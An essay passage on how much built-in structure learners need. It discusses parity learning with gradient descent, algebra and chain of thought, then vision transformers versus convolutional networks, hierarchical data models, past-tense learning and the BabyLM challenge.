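The networks were following a very faint signal. In a unit that responds when more than half of all the bits are on, the gradient differs slightly between the secret bits and the others. Gradient descent amplifies this difference step by step, and Barak and colleagues could follow the process by measuring how far the weights had moved, even while accuracy had not improved. Detecting the difference takes a number of examples that grows as n^(k−1). Doubling the length of the string multiplies that number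 by 8 if there are four secret bits and by 512 if there are ten, and with ten the signal is far too faint to use.

### Solving parity with algebra

A learner that knows the form of the rule can solve the task without following a slope. In two-valued arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0, the answer is simply the sum of the secret bits. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position is secret and 0 if it isn't, and define s₂, s₃ and so on in the same way. Each example then gives an equation, in which the s-values of the bits that are on add up to the answer. With strings of four bits, four examples can be enough:

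| String | Answer | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |
| 1110 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding two equations cancels every term they share. Adding the first and fourth gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. Adding the second and third gives s₄ = 0. The secret bits are therefore the first and third, which the learner has found without testing any of the 16 possible subsets.

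This method is called Gaussian elimination. For 100 bits it needs 100 independent equations, which about 102 random examples supply on average. It takes on the order of 100³, or a million, steps.

The contrast supports Tooby and Cosmides's argument that a mechanism for a narrower class of problems can use more methods. Elimination works only if the rule is a sum of this kind. Knowing that the rule has this form is domain-specific knowledge, even though it concerns a kind of equation and not a subject such as food or faces.

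But they expected natural selection to supply such structure, and selection also depends on partial success. If survival depended on the parity of ten cues, an animal whose instincts used nine of them would do no better than one whose instincts used none. The rule would be as hard for evolution to find as it is for gradient descent, and mathematicians devised the elimination method that can find it.

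The method is also sensitive to errors. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, a sum of 100 equations is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. Barak and colleagues report that computer scientists believe that with even a little noise, any method again needs about n^k steps to find k secret bits. Some cryptographic schemes rely on this difficulty.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can nevertheless learn parities efficiently if it uses small enough batches and someone has carefully constructed the network's starting weights. The gradient from a few examples can reveal details that an average over many would hide. The starting weights don't specify which bits are secret, but the engineer who designed them has built in a method for finding those bits, which the learner would otherwise have to discover.

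### Supplying the steps

A teacher can break the task into easier ones instead of giving the learner algebra. Suppose eight of the 100 bits are secret. The teacher splits them, in order, into four pairs and labels each example with the parity of each pair. Two more labels give the parities of the first four and the last four secret bits, and a seventh gives the parity of all eight, which is the final answer.

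To predict the first label, the learner has to find the right pair among 100 bits, and there are only 4,950 pairs. Later labels combine two earlier ones, which the learner can treat as extra bits, so even the last requires a search among only 5,565 pairs. Because each label lets the learner check one part of the solution separately, the seven searches together involve fewer than 39,000 pairs, compared with 186 billion subsets of eight.

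In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that a simple network can learn parity efficiently with such labels, but that the number of updates it needs without them grows exponentially. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT, a language model from 2018, with half of the bits secret. It learned the task easily when given the steps, but without them it had learned nothing about 32-bit strings after more than two million updates.

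Their proof extends to any function computable in polynomial time, provided the labels include the result of every small operation in the calculation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently without these intermediate results.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved a similar result for transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. A one-layer transformer can learn any parity in a single update if its training data include the correct steps. In experiments with 64-bit strings and 100,000 examples, a transformer trained only on final answers did no better than chance. A transformer trained on labelled steps also failed when it had to build on its own earlier mistakes. It succeeded when it was given the correct earlier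 steps during training, or when a filter stopped it from building on steps it had not yet learned.

In these results, the learner has much less to discover. Kim and Suzuki fixed the order of the steps and gave their network a function that turns the average of two values directly into their parity. Even the version that had to use its own earlier steps was trained on correct labels for every step. Only someone who already knows which bits are secret can write those labels, so the hard search is over before training starts.

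But people know the steps for many ordinary tasks. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment in which worked calculations, the kind of help schoolchildren get with long addition, raised a model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers from about 35 per cent to over 99 per cent.

### How much help is enough?

Recent work has tried to reduce the help that intermediate steps provide. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start training with all the steps and blank them out one level at a time, which takes three stages for eight secret bits. Each layer of the transformer learns to compute one level internally, and after training the model answers in a single pass. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a comparable result for a simplified one-layer transformer. A network can therefore hold the solution in its weights, although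 gradient descent can't find it from the final answers alone.

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model to compute parity without labelling its intermediate steps. The model first learns the parity of a few bits, then of one more, and carries forward what it has learned as an internal signal. It did much better with this signal than when trained on the same sequence of tasks without it. But the answer to each task is the intermediate step that the next task needs, so whoever arranges the tasks still supplies the steps in another form.

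A model can also practise by trial and error, with a program that checks only its final answer. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, show that learning depends on a ratio:

advantage of a step = chance of success if the model takes it / chance of success if it doesn't

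For parity, their model goes through the string and either includes or skips each bit. A correct choice helps only if all the other choices are correct too, so with d bits the ratio is 1 + 1/2^(d−1). For 100 bits, the ratio exceeds 1 by less than 10^-29. Training time grows exponentially with d.

If every wrong step instead halves the chance of success, the ratio is at least 2, and the training time grows only with the square of the number of steps. Barzilai and colleagues think most reasoning problems are closer to this case, because a language model can often recover from a mistake. That is plausible, but they base it on other research and do not measure the ratio in a real language model.

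The starting model matters as well. In one of their examples, a model has to answer 1 twice, but answering 2 twice also earns a reward on half of the problems. The model learns to succeed every time if it starts with more than a one-in-three chance of choosing 1 at each step, but if it starts with less, it learns to answer 2 twice and succeeds on only half of the problems.

Earlier training can provide a better starting point. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies models that first learn to imitate a mixture of bare answers and worked solutions to parity problems. In a simplified model, later training with rewards succeeds as long as the worked solutions are not exponentially rare. A few demonstrations can therefore be enough, although the method still depends on someone providing them.

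Writing out steps can also help a model generalise to new secrets. If a task consists of T steps with D options at each, there are D^T possible tasks. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) shows that training on roughly D of them, ignoring logarithmic factors, can in theory be enough to generalise to all the rest. Transformers that wrote out their steps for parity behaved in line with this. The training tasks have to be a fair sample, because a deliberately misleading selection may not be enough even if it includes nearly all the tasks.

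Parity is not the only task of this kind. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that a statistical query learner needs data or computation exponential in k to learn certain chains of k operations, in which each result feeds into the next. As *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out, such proofs usually concern the worst case, so a particular function may be easier.

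If every bit counts toward the parity, there is no secret subset to find, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable network that reads the bits in order can learn this version. It seems harder for transformers. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives an upper limit on a transformer's error that grows exponentially with the length of the string if the model answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out its steps. Because this is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that one-pass learning must fail.

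### A language model that can use algebra

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested the original problem of ten secret bits among 100. They trained a transformer with 75 million weights from scratch on 100,000 examples. It fitted almost all of them but scored 50.7 per cent on new strings, so it had memorised the examples without finding the rule.

They then showed 100 examples to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, and asked for a short program that would explain the answers. The prompt did not mention parity. GPT-5 could run code while it worked and propose up to five programs, and they used another 100 examples to choose among them. The chosen program was right on all 10,000 test strings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well, but GPT-5 scored 50.4 per cent when it could not run code.

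Five guessed programs can cover only a tiny fraction of 17 trillion subsets. GPT-5 probably treated the problem as a parity and used the examples to work out the secret bits, much as elimination does. It didn't have to discover that method, because its training text includes a great deal of mathematics and computer code. Singhal and colleagues call the pretrained model a "search bias", and most of that bias came from people who had already solved problems of this kind.

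The same procedure failed when the models had to predict the parity of the output of SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody has published a shortcut for this task, and both models scored about 50 per cent.

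## Recognising images with less and less built in

A photograph gives a learner far more partial clues than a hash function does, but it is also much larger than any input string in the parity tasks. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture contains 150,528 numbers. Tooby and Cosmides used vision as an example of a problem with endless solutions. In the same year, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat used statistics to reach a similar conclusion about neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992).

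They divided a learner's error into two parts. Imagine many newcomers to the wood, each with reports on a different sixteen kinds of mushroom. If they may only use rules about one feature, they will tend to settle on similar rules, but if safety depends on two features, they will all be wrong in much the same way. If they may use any of the 4.3 billion rules, the right one is available, but their verdicts on untested kinds will vary with the reports they happened to get. Statisticians call the shared mistake bias and the disagreement variance. When the task is to predict a number,

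average squared error = bias² + variance

plus any noise in the data. A learner that assumes little has low bias and high variance, and needs more examples to bring the variance down.

Geman and colleagues thought a general-purpose network could get enough examples to learn to judge loan applications, since a lender has thousands of past loans and about 20 facts on each. But for vision, they imagined a machine that could read, from raw pixels, any handwritten character a person can read, whatever the pen, surface, size, angle or lighting. A general-purpose network could learn this from enough examples, but a large enough training set existed "only in theory", and faster computers would not supply one. They concluded that engineers had to build in the important properties, and that identifying these was a harder problem than learning itself.

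Their experiment with handwritten digits supported this. One program classified a new digit by finding the most similar digits in its training set. When it compared them pixel by pixel, it did about as well as a neural network. When it measured how far one digit had to be deformed to match another, and didn't count a sideways shift as deformation, it did significantly better. The researchers had built in the fact that a shifted 7 is still a 7, so the program didn't have to learn it from examples.

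### What three kinds of network assume

A convolutional network has similar knowledge built into its design. Each unit receives input from a small window of the picture, and the same small set of weights, called a filter, is applied to every window. This design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object is the same wherever it appears.

*Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) illustrates how convolution reduces the number of weights to learn, using a picture with two rows of three pixels and a filter two pixels square, which fits in two places. A layer that connects all six pixels to two units has 12 weights to learn. The convolution sets four of them to zero and fills the other eight with four values, each used twice, so it has only four to learn. The difference grows with the size of the picture. For a greyscale picture 224 pixels square,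 a fully connected layer with one unit per pixel has about 2.5 billion weights, while a filter three pixels square has nine.

A plain multilayer network makes neither assumption. It takes in the picture as one long list of numbers and connects every number to every unit in the first layer. Scrambling the pixels of every picture in the same way would not affect how well it learned, but would make a convolutional network do much worse. As Bachmann and colleagues point out, the plain network's layers still bias it towards building complicated features out of simple ones, but that bias is not specific to vision.

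The vision transformer falls between the two. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into patches 16 pixels square and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. A picture 224 pixels square becomes 196 patches, and the transformer can combine information from any of them from the first layer onwards. Each patch also has a set of numbers marking its position, but before training these contain no information about which patches are neighbours.

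The network learned how the patches were arranged from the pictures. After training, patches that were close together or in the same row or column had similar position numbers. Some parts of the early layers drew mainly on nearby patches, much as a convolution does. When the researchers supplied the row and column of each patch instead, accuracy in one test was 64.0 per cent, compared with 64.2 per cent without them.

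### Where the transformer overtakes

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their transformers on three collections of labelled photographs. They then gave each network a final round of training on ImageNet and tested it on new pictures from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where guessing scores 0.1 per cent:

| Pretraining collection | Pictures | Base transformer | Large transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
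| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

With only 1.3 million pictures, the transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, and the large transformer did worse than the smaller one. The researchers also trained both kinds of network on random subsets of JFT-300M, Google's internal collection, to find how many pictures transformers needed to do better. With 9 million pictures, a transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that took about as much computing time. With 90 million or more, it did better. On the full collection, with nearly equal computation, the transformer scored 80.7 per cent and the convolutional network 77.5 per cent. The largest transformer reached 88.6 per cent. A large convolutional network trained on the same labelled pictures scored 87.5 per cent and needed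 about four times as much computing time. Another convolutional network, which used the JFT-300M pictures without their labels, scored about 88.5 per cent.

Bachmann and colleagues went further by testing plain networks, on pictures shrunk to 64 pixels square. Trained on ImageNet alone, their best one scored 31.7 per cent, while a small convolutional network given full-size pictures scored 69.7 per cent. Pretraining on 12 million other pictures helped a great deal. With it, a plain network scored 94.2 per cent on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, slightly above the 93.2 per cent of the convolutional network without pretraining.

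On ImageNet, the pretrained network's accuracy was only 43.3 per cent. It rose to 51.5 per cent when the researchers took 100 random crops of each test picture and averaged the answers. They suspect that the plain network has trouble finding objects that are not in the centre, which convolutions are designed to handle. So on ImageNet the convolutional design improved accuracy more than 12 million extra pictures did, although the smaller picture size may account for some of the gap.

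When more computation is available, a plain network's training data should grow faster than its number of weights. By one estimate, a network given 100 times as much computation should have about 20 times as many pictures and 5 times as many weights. For transformers, the usual advice is to increase data and weights equally, by about 10 times each.

Encoders based on the vision transformer are now standard in the leading vision models and in the parts of language models that process pictures, according to *Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer* (2026). Many of them learn without labels. *SIGMA* (2026) describes DINOv2, which learned general-purpose visual features from a curated collection of 142 million pictures, and Segment Anything, which was trained on billion-scale data and picks out objects that a user marks with a point or a box.

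The amount of data a transformer needs is not fixed either. *ViTAMINS* (2026) lists 81.8 per cent accuracy for a base-size transformer trained on ImageNet with labels, almost four points above the 2020 result for that dataset. When a design initially loses to others on little data, the cause can therefore be partly the training method rather than the design itself.

### Structure that comes back by other routes

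The patches are themselves built-in structure. They keep neighbouring pixels together, and the transformer processes every patch with the same weights. They also leave much less to learn about space, since the network has to learn the layout of a grid of 14 × 14 patches instead of 224 × 224 pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that this is why supplying each patch's row and column made no difference. They also used patches to reduce computation. Comparing every pixel with every other would involve about 2.5 billion pairs in each layer, while 196 patches make only 38,416.

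Data augmentation restores more of the built-in knowledge. Engineers flip, crop or shift the training pictures but keep the labels the same, so the network learns to ignore these changes. Bachmann and colleagues found that a plain network trained with augmentation on just the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR10 scored 75.4 per cent. A similar network pretrained on 12 million pictures without augmentation scored 69.9 per cent on the same test. Augmentation also made the network's weights more local, like those of a convolutional network.

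Data augmentation helps even networks with convolution built in. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) raised the accuracy of one such network on ImageNet from 59.8 to 73.0 per cent by augmentation alone.

Learning without labels can depend on augmentation even more. As *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) explains, contrastive methods train a network to treat altered versions of a picture as the same. Somebody has to choose alterations that suit the network's task. Changing the colours would be harmless for telling mushrooms from chairs, but it could teach the network to ignore differences it needs to tell safe mushrooms from poisonous ones.

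Another method hides some patches of an image and trains the network to predict them from the rest, which requires less built-in knowledge of what to ignore. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 include a version of this method (*Scalable In-Domain Self-Supervised Foundation Model for Dense Representation Transfer*, 2026). Used alone, it has tended to produce weaker features for classification. In the ViTAMINS comparison, a base-size transformer trained mainly to reconstruct hidden patches scored 68.0 per cent on ImageNet when a simple classifier used its fixed features, compared with 81.8 per cent for the one trained with labels.

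Some of the built-in knowledge has moved into the data, through which engineers still supply the knowledge that a shifted or mirrored object is the same object. This is knowledge about vision, so a strict reader of Tooby and Cosmides can count it as content. But there is little of it, and it applies equally to faces, mushrooms and furniture, unlike a separate mechanism for each.

The labels gave the transformers of 2020 more help. JFT-300M sorts its pictures into 18,000 categories, so the models did not have to learn which categories were worth having. Naming an object is also easier than the task Tooby and Cosmides described, reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from the light that reaches the eye.

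### Why more data can replace structure

A convolution is a special case of a plain layer, with many weights at zero and the others repeated. A plain network could therefore learn to be convolutional, but it would have to learn this from the data. A convolutional network that has learned to detect an ear in the top left corner can detect one anywhere in the image, whereas a plain network needs training examples with ears in each position.

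Bias and variance explain why the less structured network can eventually win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a structured learner has an error of 4 + 20/n after n million examples, and a freer one has an error of 1 + 200/n. The first number is the error that remains however much data there are, because the learner's assumptions are not quite true. Convolution, for example, makes it harder to use the fact that sky is usually at the top of a picture. The second number is variance, which shrinks as examples accumulate:

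| Examples | Structured learner | Freer learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 24 | 201 |
| 60 million | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 300 million | 4.1 | 1.7 |

The crossover in the transformer experiments fits the argument by Geman and colleagues that a learner with weaker assumptions needs many more examples. They were right about that, but they did not foresee collections of 300 million labelled photographs.

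The size of the collections cannot be the whole explanation either, and something else must narrow the possibilities. A learner that assumed only that similar pictures have similar labels would need examples close to every possible picture, and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which pictures can vary. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 50 such dimensions for ImageNet. The learner would then need roughly e^50, or 5 × 10^21, pictures, but ImageNet has only about 10^7.

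### Networks can learn absurd rules

A convolutional network's architecture does not prevent it from learning absurd rules. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR10's 50,000 training pictures with random ones, so that one frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship. A convolutional network learned all of them. On new pictures it scored 9.8 per cent, no better than guessing among ten categories.

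Training on random labels required no changes to the training settings and took at most a few times longer than training on true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels. Convolutional networks could even learn labels for pictures made of random noise.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with just two layers and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR10, with the images cropped as in their experiment, that is 102,352 weights. Their convolutional network had 1.6 million, enough to fit any labelling of the training pictures, and gradient descent could find weights that fit the labels it was given.

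With true labels, the same network scored 85.8 per cent on new pictures, even without augmentation or the other usual safeguards against memorising. A network without convolution but with about as many weights also fitted the training pictures perfectly, but scored only 52.4 per cent on new ones. Since both networks could memorise anything, convolution must help by making better rules easier to reach when the data allow them, rather than by making absurd rules impossible.

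*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that such a learner generalises well even though the set of rules it could learn is not simple. This fits the idea that networks tend to learn simple rules but are not limited to them.

### How a hierarchy reduces the examples needed

The preference still depends on structure in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues propose that this structure is hierarchical. A picture of a person contains a face, the face contains eyes and a mouth, and these contain edges. To measure how much this hierarchy helps learning, they invented a family of artificial tasks called the random hierarchy model.

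In one version, there are eight classes. Each class can appear as any of eight pairs of high-level features, each of those features as any of eight pairs of middle-level features, and each of these as any of eight pairs of symbols. An input is therefore a string of eight symbols, and the learner has to name its class. Pairs are assigned to features at random, but no pair stands for two features at the same level.

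Generating an input takes one choice at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom. That makes seven choices among eight options, so each class has 8^7 possible inputs, and the eight classes together have 8^8, or 16.8 million. Cagnetta and colleagues found that a network with only two layers has to see a sizeable fixed share of all possible inputs. Deep networks need far fewer examples, approximately

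number of classes × (alternatives per feature)^(number of levels)

which in this case is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. By these formulas, the gap widens rapidly as the hierarchy grows:

| Levels | Symbols in the input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.9 × 10^28 | 262,144 |

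Doubling the input's length squares the number of possible inputs but multiplies the number of examples needed by only eight. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length, while the number of examples grows polynomially, since here it is eight times the cube of the length.

Deep networks manage this by finding synonyms, different pairs that stand for the same feature. If the pairs AB and CD are synonyms, swapping one for the other never changes the class, so inputs that begin with AB are divided among the classes in the same proportions as inputs that begin with CD. Pairs that are not synonyms usually have different proportions. A learner can therefore discover synonyms by counting, before it has learned anything about the higher levels. Once it treats synonyms alike, the eight symbols reduce to four features, then to two, and finally to the class.

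The formula gives the number of examples at which the counts become reliable. With three levels, the proportions for different pairs typically vary by about 35 per cent of their average. Random error hides these differences when there are few examples, but it falls to about 35 per cent at 4,096 examples, and beyond that the real differences begin to stand out. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the inner layers of trained networks stopped reacting to swapped synonyms at about this number of examples.

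The first level of the hierarchy gives a detectable signal of its own, so the learner doesn't have to get the whole hierarchy right at once. The researchers confirmed this by removing the signal, arranging the rules so that every pair occurred equally often with every class. A deep convolutional network whose layout matched the hierarchy then performed close to chance, even after seeing more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. Parity is the simplest case of this altered task.

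The successful networks did not need the hierarchy built in in detail. Even deep plain networks, which start with no information about which symbols are neighbours, learned the task with a number of examples that grew only polynomially. Depth was necessary but not sufficient, because deep networks failed when the researchers trained them in a way that kept their inner layers from learning new features. For this family of tasks, a general bias towards building features in layers can replace the built-in content that Tooby and Cosmides argued was needed, provided the data contain partial clues.

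It is less certain how far this explains real vision. Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 alternatives per feature, and estimate that CIFAR10 should require about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But that range is wide, and they chose the assumed values because these seemed reasonable, not by measuring photographs.

The model also leaves out the important fact that an object can be anywhere in a picture, because each of its features has a fixed place in the string. This probably explains why convolution, which uses the same filter everywhere, makes an enormous difference on ImageNet but would not reduce the number of examples needed at all in a simplified version of the task, according to the researchers' calculations.

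## Learning grammar, from the past tense to child-sized corpora

Sentences have parts within parts, like the strings in the random hierarchy model. Nobody labels the parts for a child, and any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many grammars, yet children settle on much the same grammar as the people around them. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that children are born with universal grammar, a set of constraints on the grammars they will consider. Tooby and Cosmides treated grammar as their best example of something a content-free learner could not acquire. They also thought neural networks were already having trouble with grammar, and cited the English past tense.

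### Rumelhart and McClelland's network

Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", and fewer than 200 are irregular. Children often say "came" at first, then say "comed" for a while, and later return to "came". The usual explanation was that they memorise a few forms, discover the rule and apply it too widely.

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that followed the same course without containing a rule. It had 460 input units for the sounds of the verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, with a weight for each input-output pair, 211,600 in all. The units could not represent the order of sounds directly, so the researchers encoded each word as overlapping triples of sounds. "Came", for example, has one triple for its opening sounds, one for k-ay-m and one for its ending. The network first learned ten common verbs, eight of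 them irregular. When the researchers added 410 more, most of them regular, it began to add "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, but later recovered.

In a long critique published in 1988, Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince pointed out that the network failed on about a third of the regular verbs it had not seen in training. It produced "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "squakt" for "squat". It produced no output strong enough to count for "jump" and "pump". A speaker who has just learned the verb "jump" can say "jumped" at once, because the rule applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like. The network had learned only which sounds go with which, so a verb unlike its training verbs could set off a mixture of several patterns.

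Some of the trouble came from breaking words into triples. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means very straight, but both words contain the same set of triples, so the network couldn't have distinguished them. It also had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, since they sound the same. Pinker and Prince traced the phase in which the network produced "comed" to the researchers' sudden switch from ten mostly irregular verbs to 420 mostly regular ones, but children's vocabularies don't change that abruptly.

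They also objected that the network could learn to reverse the sounds of every verb about as easily as it could learn to copy them, though no known language forms its past tense that way. If people find some rules natural and others nearly unthinkable, a model of human learning should learn the natural ones more easily. Researchers took up this objection again decades later in experiments on language models.

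### The same verbs thirty years later

These criticisms showed that one small network was a poor model of English verbs. Tooby and Cosmides took them as a sign of a more general problem, but later networks are better evidence about that.

Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the task in 2018 with a kind of network that engineers had developed for machine translation. It reads a verb one sound at a time and writes out the past tense in the same way, so it needs no triples. They trained it on most of a list of about 4,000 English verbs. It learned nearly all of these, including the irregular ones, and got about 99 per cent of the unseen regular verbs right. It usually gave unseen irregular verbs a regular ending, as a person who had never heard them would, and it produced no forms like "membled".

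The gain came from a better general method for handling sequences, without a built-in rule about "-ed". But the researchers gave the network a list that paired each verb with its past tense, in phonetic spelling. A child has to work out from ordinary talk that "walk" and "walked" belong together.

Kirov and Cotterell also compared their network with people's judgements of made-up verbs and reported a reasonable match. Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater repeated the comparison in 2019 and found that the match varied a good deal with the network's random starting weights. Even when they treated each trained network as one participant and pooled the results, an older rule-based model fitted people better. Kate McCurdy, Goldwater and Adam Lopez found a related problem in 2020 with German plurals, which have several endings, none of them used for a majority of nouns. A similar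 network extended the most common ending to new nouns but did not reproduce the variety in German speakers' answers.

So networks can learn the past tense, including the part that Pinker and Prince thought needed a rule. Researchers still dispute whether they learn it as people do. A language model may also rely more on resemblance to known words than on rules. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked one to turn invented adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity" or "-ness". For types of adjective that vary between the two endings in English, a model based on analogy with stored words predicted the language model's choices much better than a rule-based model did.

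### How many words children and models get

The past tense is a small part of grammar, and a list of 4,000 verbs is a reasonable amount of help in learning it. For a whole language, the amount of help can be compared with what children hear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that children are exposed to between 2 and 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. At that rate, a child has heard about 10 to 35 million words by the age of five and 24 to 84 million by twelve. Other estimates are higher. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives a figure of about 50 million by the age of five, an age at which several studies find that children process sentences much as adults do.

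Language models are trained on far more words than a child hears. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives training totals of 2 trillion tokens for the largest version of Llama 2 and 3.6 trillion for PaLM 2, both from 2023. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 270,000 times as many words as a thirteen-year-old has heard, which is at most 100 million.

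A model trained on that much text uses English grammar fluently, which shows that a learner can get grammar from text without a module for it. This is little evidence about whether a child could do the same from the smaller amount of language a child encounters. Tooby and Cosmides's claim about speed has to be tested on that smaller amount.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, begun in 2023, to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. The limit is 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a mixture of children's books, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and transcribed speech, some of it addressed to children. Since 2024, entrants can also choose their own text within the limit.

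The main test of grammar is BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The table shows how the winners of the first three rounds scored. In 2025 the organisers gave separate awards for performance on language tasks and for resemblance to people, and the figures for that year belong to the winners on language tasks:

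| Year | Passes through the text | BLiMP, 100 million words | BLiMP, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unlimited | 85% | 80% |
| 2024 | Unlimited | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| 2025 | About ten | 77% | 71% |

For comparison, Llama 2 scored 84 per cent in 2023 after training on about 20,000 times as much text as the larger track allowed. GPT-BERT, which won both tracks in 2024, learned partly by predicting the next word and partly by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that its best score was only 2.5 points below the human score.

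That human figure is how often individual judges gave the expected answer. Bazin and colleagues suggest that the judges' combined verdict, 96 per cent, may be the fairer comparison, since each judge saw only 335 pairs and a model is tested on all 67,000. The best model scores ten points below that combined figure.

The early winners also had the advantage of going through their training text far more often than a child could. The 2023 winner went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, and through the 10 million words of the smaller track more than 2,000 times. In the larger track that amounts to some 45 billion words, which would take a child over 6,000 years at 7 million words a year. Hu and colleagues found that entries with more computation tended to score higher. Tooby and Cosmides had conceded that computing power could make up for a lack of structure, and here the amount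 needed was large but feasible.

In 2025 the organisers capped the number of words a model could see in training, counting repeats, at 1 billion for the 100-million-word track and 100 million for the smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the versions of GPT-BERT that the organisers had retrained under the cap. In the two text-only tracks, models trained with more computation no longer scored clearly better.

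The cap on repetition still applies in the fourth round, which adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The best English score on the leaderboard in May 2026 was 80.75 per cent with about 100 million words, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). For 10 million words, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists July scores of 71.7 per cent for an official GPT-BERT baseline and 71.2 per cent for a network with well under half as many weights. GPT-BERT had reached 81.2 per cent in 2024 with the same number of words. Unlimited repetition probably accounts for much of the gap, though the 2024 version also used different text and a different mix of training tasks.

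### What child-sized models still get wrong

BLiMP covers grammar that is very common in ordinary text, but arguments for innate grammar usually concern constructions that children rarely hear. The classic example is a yes/no question with a relative clause in its subject. To turn "The woman who isn't hungry is picking mushrooms" into a question, English speakers move the "is" of the main clause and say "Is the woman who isn't hungry picking mushrooms?" A learner who had heard only simple questions might think the rule was to move whichever auxiliary comes first, which would produce "Isn't the woman who hungry is picking mushrooms?" Both rules work for "The woman is hungry," but the correct one depends on how the words group into clauses, not just on their order.

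Bazin and colleagues review a study in which Aditya Yedetore and others trained neural networks on nearly 10 million words from transcripts of conversations with children. A transformer favoured the correct rule in 26 per cent of the test cases, and an older type of network did so in 15 per cent. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so both networks preferred the incorrect rule, which children avoid.

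The two networks also did badly on other rare constructions. They scored 31 and 49 per cent on pairs that tested sentences like "Which article did you file without reading?", where the article is both the thing filed and the thing not read. On PoSH-Bench, a broader test of such cases, a version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent and one trained on 50 million scored 69 per cent. These models scored barely above chance on question formation, and more text did not help.

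Knowledge of the world was weaker still. On a test of facts about physical objects and social situations, the best entry of 2024 scored 58.4 per cent, against 50 for guessing. Much of what a large model learns from trillions of words may therefore be knowledge of this kind, and only a small share the grammar that BLiMP tests. Results on the made-up past tenses fell somewhere in between. Charpentier and colleagues found that models' agreement with people on these stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then began to rise.

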